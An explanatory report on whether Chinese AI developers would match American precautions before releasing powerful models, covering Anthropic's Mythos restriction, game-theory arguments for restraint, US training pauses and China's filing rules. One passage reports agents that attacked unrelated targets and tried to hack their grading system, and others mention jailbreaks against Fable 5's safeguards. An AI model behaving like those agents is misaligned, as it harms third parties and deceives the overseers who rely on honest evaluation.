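# Would China match precautions before releasing powerful AI models? What the public evidence shows

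## What would count as matching another developer's precautions?

An AI developer can take precautions with a new model by testing it for dangerous abilities, building protections around it, limiting who gets it, or not releasing it. Whether developers in China would take such precautions as readily as developers in the United States became a practical question on 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview was a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time.

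Anthropic's reason was the model's skill at attacking software. The company reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could fix their systems before attackers had comparable tools. By early June the group had grown to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude 'Fable 5' Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

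No one else had access, including China's security industry. Claude models are officially unavailable in China. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates analysts there from the consulting firm IDC, who complained that Chinese vendors were "completely excluded" and would have to find and patch flaws on their own that Glasswing members could look up.

On 2 June President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber capability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order does not create any power to require a licence.

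A week later Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, went to the public; Claude Mythos 5, with fewer, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, after a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 26 June the government cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions, as Albergotti and Smith reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July.

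OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. White House offices asked it to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of approved partners at first. This was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI got the go-ahead for a broad launch in early July. In September, both companies were still restricting access to their strongest cyber capabilities. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, and OpenAI limited the most powerful cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of trusted testers.

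### Six parts of a precaution

Precaution before release has six parts that an outsider can look for. A fair comparison has to take them separately, because a developer can point to any one of them as evidence of caution.

Testing for dangerous capabilities comes first, because a developer can't act on a danger it hasn't looked for. These tests measure whether a model could help cause severe harm, such as a cyberattack or an attack with a biological weapon. Whether two developers' tests match depends on which harms they tested for, how hard the testers tried, whether they also tested the model with its protections off, and whether they finished before the release. If a developer reports finding nothing, the model may be harmless, or the testers may not have tried hard enough to find the danger.

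The second part is a threshold fixed in advance, meaning a written statement of which result will lead to which action. OpenAI has one in its safety framework, the published policy in which a developer states which risks it tests for and how it will respond to them. A model at the "critical" level for cybersecurity can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Setting the threshold early matters because commercial pressure is highest once a model is ready for release. The Mythos decision is harder to score on this part because Anthropic justified it in the Glasswing announcement by what it had observed in the model, and named no threshold that had obliged it to act.

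Someone must also have the power to block a release, whether a chief executive, a board committee or a regulator. The best evidence of this power is a refusal or delay that required the developer to give something up. Anthropic's decision in April qualifies, as does OpenAI's choice to slow Astra's release for more safety testing. The motives behind such decisions are less clear. One Chinese technology account, translated by ChinaTalk, interpreted the Mythos launch as both real concern about safety and a statement about pricing power, since customers who wanted the strongest model would have to join Glasswing and pay a premium. Both readings may be right, and outsiders can seldom distinguish between the two motives. Conduct is easier to establish, which is a good reason to score both Chinese and American developers on what they do.

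The fourth part is safeguards, meaning any measures that reduce the harm a released model can do. They range from training the model to decline certain requests to restricting its release so that only selected users get the model or some of its capabilities.

Disclosure lets outsiders judge a developer's other precautions. Anthropic published 244 pages on Mythos Preview's capabilities, the first time it had issued such a document for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. By contrast, the US government finalised its framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not published the text by 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions*.

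The last precaution is outside oversight, which can include powers to test a model and to stop its use. Before Fable 5's launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to the model, in a letter that gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company complied, but argued that a power to block releases should rest on a transparent process set out in statute. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, judged the government's scheme "voluntary" in name only. The sequence of events it relies on is not in dispute. American oversight in 2026 had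 real force but followed poor procedure, and a Chinese regulator that blocked a release without publishing its reasons would be doing much the same thing.

Two developers can publish the same policy and take very different precautions. Suppose both write, "We assess every model for serious cyber risk before release and apply appropriate safeguards." The first gives expert testers a month with an unprotected version, writes down in advance the score at which it will restrict access, and offers the model only through its own servers. The second runs a set of multiple-choice questions over a weekend, decides afterwards what the score means, and posts the model for anyone to download. Both may publish their scores, so they match on disclosure and, loosely, on testing, but only the first has a threshold. The public gets far less protection from the second, and a reader couldn't tell that from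 the shared sentence. Written policies, including DeepSeek's, need to be read with this in mind. Conversely, a developer with no published policy may test thoroughly and hold a model back without telling anyone.

In June, Anthropic pointed out that the industry had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. It proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Until developers share a scale like this, comparing one company's "strong safeguards" with another's requires looking at the tests behind them.

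### Why the release channel matters

A trained model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds. A developer can release open weights, which means publishing them for download, but it can't recall them or control their use afterward. Or it can run a hosted service, keeping the weights on its own machines and giving people access through a website or programming interface. It can then filter, log and cut off use. The filters and monitors around a hosted model are its guardrails.

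Fable 5 shows how much can depend on them. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check for potentially harmful cyber work while a customer uses the model. When a classifier flags a request, the request goes instead to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a margin of safety, and estimated at launch that they would be triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. After the Amazon report, the company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. The fix took less than three weeks and reached every user at once.

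None of this machinery comes with downloaded weights. *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, an article in The Next Web, notes that no developer can enforce a guardrail once the weights are public. The tendency to refuse dangerous requests does stay in the weights, but people who have them can train it away. The UK institute, quoted in The Decoder, describes the result as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The institute also lists benefits: users can run an open model privately, adapt it, save money, and build on something that no provider can alter or shut down. The danger also comes from providers being unable to alter or shut down the model.

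The same model can therefore be acceptable to offer as a hosted service but reckless to release as open weights. A developer that plans to publish weights has to judge how safe the model will be with every guardrail removed, and has to get this right the first time because the weights can't be recalled. This matters a great deal for China, whose leading developers have published the weights of many of their best models, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to theirs. But the risk depends on how a model is released, whichever country it comes from. American open-weight models can't be recalled either, and Chinese companies can put guardrails around their hosted services.

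### *Anquan*: one word for safety and security

Chinese documents are also difficult to interpret because the word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and covers anything from workplace accidents to hacked computers to political stability. Translators into English have to choose between the two words. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, English-speaking readers took the new name as a change of priorities, but the two names can be identical in Chinese.

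Translating *anquan* as either "safety" or "security" can mislead readers. An "AI safety assessment" in a translated rule may deal mostly with banned political content, when a reader would expect tests for help with biological weapons or for loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, correct or shut down an AI system. Readers may also dismiss a document on "AI security" as being about censorship or national defence, even if it discusses those dangers at length. Similarly, a company's large *anquan* team might consist of content moderators, people who test models for dangerous skills, or both. The only remedy is to check which harms the text names and what it requires anyone to do about them.

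These are the Chinese organisations that matter most to the question:

| Organisation | What it is |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund; known for its open-weight models |
| Moonshot AI | Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models |
| Z.ai | Beijing company, formerly Zhipu, that makes the GLM models |
| MiniMax | Shanghai developer; like Z.ai, it went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 |
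| Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud group that makes the Qwen models |
| ByteDance | Owner of TikTok; makes the Doubao chatbot and the models behind it |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Internet regulator; runs the filing procedure, in which public AI services register after a security assessment |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Sets industrial policy for technology companies |
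| Ministry of Science and Technology | Directs research policy and research ethics |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning body |
| Ministry of Public Security | National police, with responsibility for cybercrime |
| TC260 | National committee that drafts cybersecurity standards, including those for AI |

### How far behind Chinese models are

How soon a Chinese developer faces a decision like Anthropic's depends on how far its models trail American ones. Analysts usually express that gap in months. They take a leading open-weight model and find when a closed model, whose developer doesn't release the weights, first performed as well. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, the result is also a rough measure of China's lag.

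On general benchmarks, the lag was three to four months in the first half of 2026. In April, Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many benchmarks into one index, gave the best open models 54 points and the leading closed model 60 (*Recent open weights model launches*, 2026). A lag in months expresses such a gap as the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score. On the same index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* put the lag at 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June, down from nearly ten for DeepSeek V3 at the end of 2024. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, found an average lag of four months in early 2026.

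In cybersecurity the lag looks somewhat longer. In July the UK institute, AISI, put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its earlier internal tests. On 70 short tasks, in fields such as reverse engineering and cryptography, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must complete a long attack, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. The seven-month figure deserves more weight because long attacks are closer to what a real intruder does.

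These figures exclude any stronger models that developers in either country may have but that nobody outside has tested. Comparisons of open with closed models also miss any Chinese model whose maker keeps the weights. Still, adding AISI's longer figure of seven months to April 2026 gives November. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). His upper figure would extend the window to the spring of 2027. These dates may be too early, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump. Even so, Chinese developers should expect to face the choice Anthropic faced in April at about the end of 2026 or soon after.

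Given the lag, a fair comparison sets a Chinese model from December 2026 against American models of equal skill, whatever their release dates, because developers don't owe precautions against abilities their models lack. But timing still matters. By the time a follower catches up, the same ability may be on sale elsewhere, so one more release adds less danger. Anthropic made this argument in its own defence in June, when it showed that other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. A Chinese developer could also make it in good faith. The argument is weakest when the earlier model has guardrails or is available only to vetted users, because a downloadable model of equal skill would then give attackers something they could not get before.

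## Does restraint make sense if a rival may not match it?

If a rival will have the same ability within months, a developer may see little point in waiting. Americans who take this view usually put it briefly: if we hold back, China won't, so holding back achieves nothing. A Chinese developer could say the same about American companies. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The rival will soon have an equally dangerous model.
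2. The rival will release it without comparable precautions.
3. Nothing the first developer does will change that.
4. Once the rival has released its model, the public is no safer than if the first developer had released one too.
5. Holding back costs the first developer something important, such as revenue or a technical lead.

The first four lead to "achieves nothing". The fifth adds that restraint does harm.

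### Testing the premises

The premise about timing is well supported, since Chinese models trail American ones by only months. But during those months, only the first developer can decide whether to release a model that capable.

The claim that the rival will release carelessly is a forecast stated as a fact. Chinese law, company policies and past releases all help show how likely it is, and any chance that the rival will be careful matters when deciding whether restraint makes sense.

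One side's restraint may change how its rival behaves. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, warns that a close race would push private companies in both countries to release models faster and with fewer precautions. If so, a hasty release by one side makes a hasty release by the other more likely, and a delay may ease some of the pressure. The same paper says China has stayed close partly through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A model that only vetted partners can use is harder to distil, so restraint may also slow the rival down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei describes another way one company's restraint can influence others. He says that recruits who choose Anthropic for a safety practice tell the companies they turned down, which then take an interest in the practice.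 This is a company's flattering account of itself, and the effect depends on companies competing for the same staff. American and Chinese developers compete for staff much less than American developers do with each other.

For some kinds of harm, restraint still protects people after a rival releases its own model. A few months' warning gives developers time to fix software flaws, and a later Chinese release would not undo those fixes. Anthropic reported that with Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

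Accidents are different again, because each careless developer adds its own risk. Suppose two developers each have a 10% chance of losing control of a model with catastrophic results. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 19%. If one developer eliminates its risk through precautions, that chance falls to 10%, even if the other changes nothing. The premise is closest to the truth for misuse of open weights, where a single release can give every attacker the same tool.

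How much a developer loses through restraint depends heavily on what it gives up. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of the safety rules then under discussion in the United States. He guessed that a large developer would spend about $25 million on dangerous-capability tests, against $25 billion or more to train a next-generation model. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total nearer 1% of training costs, and he added another 1% for likely later requirements such as outside audits. With that 2% total, an American advantage of 10 to 1 in computing power would shrink to about 9.8 to 1. By comparison, he cited an estimate that one proposed relaxation of chip export controls would cut it to about 2 to 1.

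Alexander's estimate is a good answer to people who say that testing and disclosure will lose the race. It has little bearing on Anthropic's decision in April, because none of the rules he assessed would make a company keep a finished model off the market for months.

### Two games with different answers

Game theorists use two standard games to describe this kind of choice. In both, an American and a Chinese developer each decide whether to hold back a dangerous AI model or release it. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. In each cell, the American developer's payoff comes first.

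The first game is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | China holds back | China releases |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | −2, 8 |
| **US releases** | 8, −2 | 0, 0 |

Here each developer does better by releasing, whatever the other does. If the Chinese developer waits, the American developer gets 8 by releasing and 4 by waiting. If the Chinese developer releases, the American developer gets 0 by releasing and −2 by waiting. The same numbers apply to the Chinese developer, so both release and get 0, although each would have got 4 if both had waited.

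An assurance game differs in one respect. Releasing alone now brings 3 instead of 8:

| | China holds back | China releases |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | −2, 3 |
| **US releases** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

Now each developer does best by doing what the other does. It is therefore stable for both to wait or for both to release, and which outcome occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

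The two games need different remedies. In an assurance game, each side will hold back if it has credible information that the other is doing so. In a prisoner's dilemma, that information makes releasing more tempting, so the payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty or the prospect of future rounds. If each side would respond to a release by never holding back again, then with the numbers above, holding back is worthwhile as long as each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. AI developers release new models every few months, which helps by making further rounds likely, but a developer that expects one model to settle the contest would not be swayed by the prospect of future rounds.

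So the key question is how well a developer, or its government, would do by releasing alone. A lasting commercial or military advantage raises that payoff, while harm at home lowers it. Anyone who downloads a Chinese model that can break into networks can use it on Chinese networks too, and an AI system beyond human control would threaten the country that built it. Developers still have a commercial incentive to release, because they collect the revenue while the public bears most of the damage. A government that cares about the damage may therefore be in an assurance game even when its companies are in a prisoner's dilemma.

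The assurance game seems to better describe the decision to publish the weights of a model skilled at cyberattack, at least between governments. The prisoner's dilemma is a more plausible description of the race to build AI far more capable than today's, because coming first may bring a large and permanent advantage. People who disagree about restraint are often thinking about different decisions.

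### The break-even rule

A leading developer has to choose before it knows what its rival will do. Suppose that if the leader releases, the rival will release too, and call the value of that outcome zero. If the leader holds back and the rival matches it, the leader gains G. If the rival doesn't match it, the leader loses L. With p as the chance of being matched, the expected value of holding back is:

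pG − (1 − p)L

This is above zero when pG is greater than L − pL, which rearranges to:

p > L / (G + L)

With G = 4 and L = 2, the threshold is 2/6, or one in three. The leader should hold back if it thinks the chance that China will match it is higher than that, even if it thinks China probably won't.

The calculation changes if restraint is useful even when nobody matches it. Suppose the delay gives defenders some months to patch flaws, and this is worth 1 on the same scale. The loss from unmatched restraint then falls from 2 to 1, and the threshold falls from one in three to one in five. If the patching is worth 2, the threshold is zero. If it's worth 3, the leader does better by holding back whatever the rival does, and the argument from rivalry fails. Mythos Preview may have been such a case, given how many flaws it found in widely used software. But defenders fix the worst flaws first,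 so the benefit shrinks with time while the lost revenue keeps growing, which favours limited delays.

The rule also depends on the rival reacting to the leader. If the rival would choose the same way regardless, the leader has to compare the payoff when both hold back with the payoff from releasing alone. In the assurance game above, those payoffs are 4 and 3, so the gain is only 1 and the threshold rises to two in three. In the prisoner's dilemma there is no gain. Restraint is therefore worth more when the rival can see it.

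### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, analyses a harsher contest, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Because precautions slow a team down, its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

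A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

When every team's capability is public, a leader ahead by a margin d chooses a safety level of d/e, up to a maximum of 1, where e is the level of enmity between teams. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. For example, a lead of 0.2 is a fifth of the speed a team would gain by dropping every precaution. With that lead and total enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e is 0.25, the leader chooses 0.8, and the chance is 20%.

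In general, the paper finds that more teams and more enmity can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Information about teams' capabilities can increase it too, because teams that know the race is close also know that a small cut in safety could win it. But Armstrong and his co-authors did not model teams that could check each other's precautions.

The paper's model assumes that one winner takes everything, that teams choose only once, and that they can't make agreements and have no regulator. Companies releasing AI models in 2026 did so repeatedly, under some government pressure, and none had won permanently. The paper's model is therefore more relevant to a final race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than to the release of another coding model.

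### Why open weights give the least careful developer the last word

When developers offer their models only as hosted services, each controls the danger from its own models and can still correct its mistakes. Once one developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, attackers can get its dangerous abilities however careful the other developers are, so the others' safety depends on the least careful developer capable of building such a model.

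So the number of capable developers matters a great deal. Suppose five can build a model that lets amateurs break into company networks, and each has an 80% chance of keeping the weights private. If they decide independently, the chance that all five keep them private is 0.8^5, or about 33%. That leaves about a 67% chance that at least one publishes its weights, even though each was probably going to be careful. A law or a strong industry norm improves the odds by making the decisions less independent. It would have to cover American developers that publish weights as well as Chinese ones.

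A developer can undermine other companies' restraint only once its own models are capable enough. If an American company reaches a dangerous ability in April and the first Chinese company reaches it in November, nothing the Chinese company publishes before November can spread that ability. The American company's restraint protects the public for those seven months. After that, continued protection also depends on the Chinese company, and then on each other company that catches up. A lagging rival's carelessness therefore limits how long the leader's restraint is useful, but it gives the leader no reason to release in April.

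### The American training pauses

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began holding back training as well as releases. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for concern: early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity, and an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a swarm of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

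Two weeks later Anthropic temporarily halted some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In late September OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models. It also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

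On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work.

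In *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay published the same day in November, OpenAI argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company also said its September pause in training and evaluation had done real harm to its competitive position, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between 12% and 23% of a lead of six to twelve months, far more than Alexander's 1 or 2%. Anthropic would lose at most that share of its lead to Chinese developers, even if they kept going at full speed and Anthropic never made up the time.

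These pauses are good evidence that a company in a close race can slow down without a promise from its rivals. The companies probably had mixed reasons, since a pause in training can also free chips for customers. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan. The companies also supplied their own accounts of what they gave up by pausing.

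### The dispute over acting alone

A week after disclosing the delay, Amodei wrote on 6 December that the US industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He put the chance of China joining at "very low", adding "but we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026). The pause would also have to be verifiable, as Betz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*.

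This is compatible with Anthropic's own delay. Amodei distinguishes a pause, which stops development, from "pacing", which slows it enough for safety work to keep up. In his November essay he called a pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and the technology can be made safe. The break-even rule supports a similar distinction. If "very low" means 5%, and G is still 4, restraint is worthwhile only when the loss from being unmatched is below about 0.2. A short delay might meet that test, but on Amodei's view of what Chinese leadership in AI would mean, an open-ended halt that let China take the lead would not.

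Amodei would rather gain time by slowing China down. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) lists Amodei's proposals in *美만 AI 개발 멈춰선 안 돼⋯앤트로픽, 中 포함 국제공조 강조*: export controls on AI chips, a crackdown on distillation and tighter security at laboratories. Amodei expects these to yield at least one or two years for safety work. He also thinks Beijing might slow down on its own, because AI could threaten Communist Party rule. If he's right about that, the two governments are closer to an assurance game than his talk of a race suggests.

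In its May paper, Anthropic argued for a long lead over China. It said tighter controls could let the United States and its allies lock in an advantage of 12 to 24 months, which would ease the pressure to skip precautions. It also expected safety talks with China to go best when the American advantage is large. If a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos Preview first, Anthropic said, the Communist Party would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure. Precautions before public release would not address this last risk, because it depends on who builds the model.

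A lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses some of it to improve safety. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example. But the company also sells AI in competition with the Chinese developers it wants to constrain. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the critic Dave Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. He noted, however, that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and he questioned whether the industry should police itself.

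Chinese commentators go further and treat talk of safety as a means of preserving American dominance. Ma's *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (2026), published on 8 December in the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, quoted Liu Wei of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who said that Amodei's position uses safety as a tool and applies zero-sum logic to risks that face all of humanity. Another commentator in the article objected to using "security" to justify technological blockades and said cooperation had to rest on equality and mutual trust.

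A self-interested motive doesn't make a warning false, and the same commentators agree that the risks are serious. Their objection is stronger as a prediction about Chinese behaviour, because a Chinese developer has less reason to match an American company's restraint if it believes the purpose is to keep it behind. In the formula from *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader is more careful when its lead is larger and less careful when enmity is higher. If export controls doubled both the American lead and the enmity, the leader would be no more careful than before.

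## What must a Chinese developer do by law before releasing a model?

Before offering a chatbot to the public in mainland China, a Chinese developer must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The assessment mostly checks for content that is illegal or unacceptable in China. It does not test whether the model can attack computer networks, help someone make a biological weapon or escape human control. A developer that only posts a model's weights for download may not have to file.

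### From finished model to public service

The main rules for a Chinese company that wants to offer its model as a chatbot are in the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The internet regulator and six other agencies issued the measures together, and they took effect on 15 August 2023.

The company must first work out whether it has to file. Article 17 applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which roughly means services that could influence what many people think or help them organise. The Measures don't define the phrase, but a general chatbot for the public is the standard case.

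The next step is the security assessment. The standards committee TC260 published the first detailed instructions for it in 2024, in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). The company may assess itself or hire an outside assessor. It marks each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, and attaches evidence. If the company assesses itself, its legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person who checked its legality must all sign the report. Much of the assessment that the regulator receives is therefore the company's own work.

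The company then files through its local internet office, and the national regulator completes the filing. An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed goes through registration, a lighter procedure that local offices handle. Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAC Filing System* (2026), a guide for businesses, lists algorithm filing as a separate procedure with its own documents and timetable.

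After launch, the company must prominently display the model's name and filing number. If it discovers illegal output, it must stop the output, retrain the model and report to the authorities. It also needs a procedure for reassessing the model after an important update.

Lawyers and researchers generally treat filing as a condition of launch, but Article 17 is less explicit. It requires the assessment and the filing but sets no deadline for either, and it doesn't mention approval. The Measures also give no grounds for refusing a filing, no time limit for a decision and no way to appeal. Under TC260-003, a failed item doesn't by itself disqualify a company, which can report that it meets the requirements only in part, explain why, and describe how it plans to meet the rest. Presumably a company whose filing stalls fixes the problem and tries again.

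If a company launches anyway, Article 21 allows the authorities to warn it, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. The Cybersecurity Law and other statutes carry further penalties, and crimes can be prosecuted. The regulator can also have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had completed registration. These are the latest official totals, from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice dated 20 November. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts total filings at 748 at the end of 2025, which means 497 were added in the next ten months, compared with 446 in all of 2025. The totals show that filing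 is routine, but the November notice gives no figure for refusals or abandoned applications, so it's impossible to tell from them how strict the process is.

### What the assessment tests

A national standard based on TC260-003, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, which doesn't bind companies as a law does. But its drafters wrote it to support filing, so a company that ignores it takes a risk. The text, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists 31 risks in five groups. To meet the standard, a company must write at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

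| Group | Risks listed | Minimum questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 | Subverting state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | Ethnicity, belief, sex, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 140 | Privacy, personal information, defamation, harm to health |
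| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | 40 | Seriously inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company chooses how to fill the other 870. At least three items in the first group are plainly political: subversion, separatism, and harm to national security or the national image. Nine items concern discrimination, and two concern privacy, one on private life and one on personal data.

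Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank and check the model's answers by hand. They also use keywords or classifiers to check the answers to at least 1,000 questions. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

Two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, test whether the model refuses the right questions. One holds questions it should refuse and the other holds questions it should answer. The developer tests the model on at least 300 questions from each, and it must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second bank includes questions on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse all questions about politics. The bank sizes and all these pass rates are the same as in TC260-003.

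The company also has to check its training data. It must drop any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". In a hand-checked sample of at least 4,000 items, at least 96% must be clean.

The 31 risks don't include cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. A company could put questions about malware or pathogens under "terrorism", "endangering national security" or "other content prohibited by laws", but the standard doesn't require it to. The standard does require companies to check a model for backdoors and monitor for attacks on it, but these checks don't measure whether the model could attack anyone else. The distinction is easy to miss because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

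In the 2024 document, TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to AI's possible use in writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or threshold for any of these dangers. The requirements in the 2025 standard don't mention them, so on paper the assessment moved slightly further from catastrophic risk. The AI Safety Governance Framework does cover both weapons and loss of control, but it is non-binding.

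Adding weapons questions to the existing bank wouldn't be enough, because a 90% pass rate suits harms that are small each time they occur. If a model gives usable help with a weapon one time in ten, and attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting help at least once. The tests also measure what a model agrees to say, whereas a dangerous-capability test measures what it can do when experts push it as hard as they can. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, take the standard's numerical thresholds as a sign that regulators are willing to set safety standards based on capability. That seems generous, since none of those thresholds measures a dangerous capability.

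It's also uncertain how closely companies follow the standard. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated both texts, doubts that companies racing to release new models will follow such standards fully, and it thinks China's standards body has become less transparent.

### What falls outside the procedure

Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A developer therefore does not have to file anything to train a very capable model, run it internally for months and let it write the company's code. An accident during that time would happen before the filing procedure began.

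The Measures also don't cover services offered only abroad, and "abroad" here includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The 2025 standard is less clear about this because its definition of a generative AI service mentions only "the public", while the earlier TC260-003 specified the public within the People's Republic. But a recommended standard can't extend the reach of the Measures it supports.

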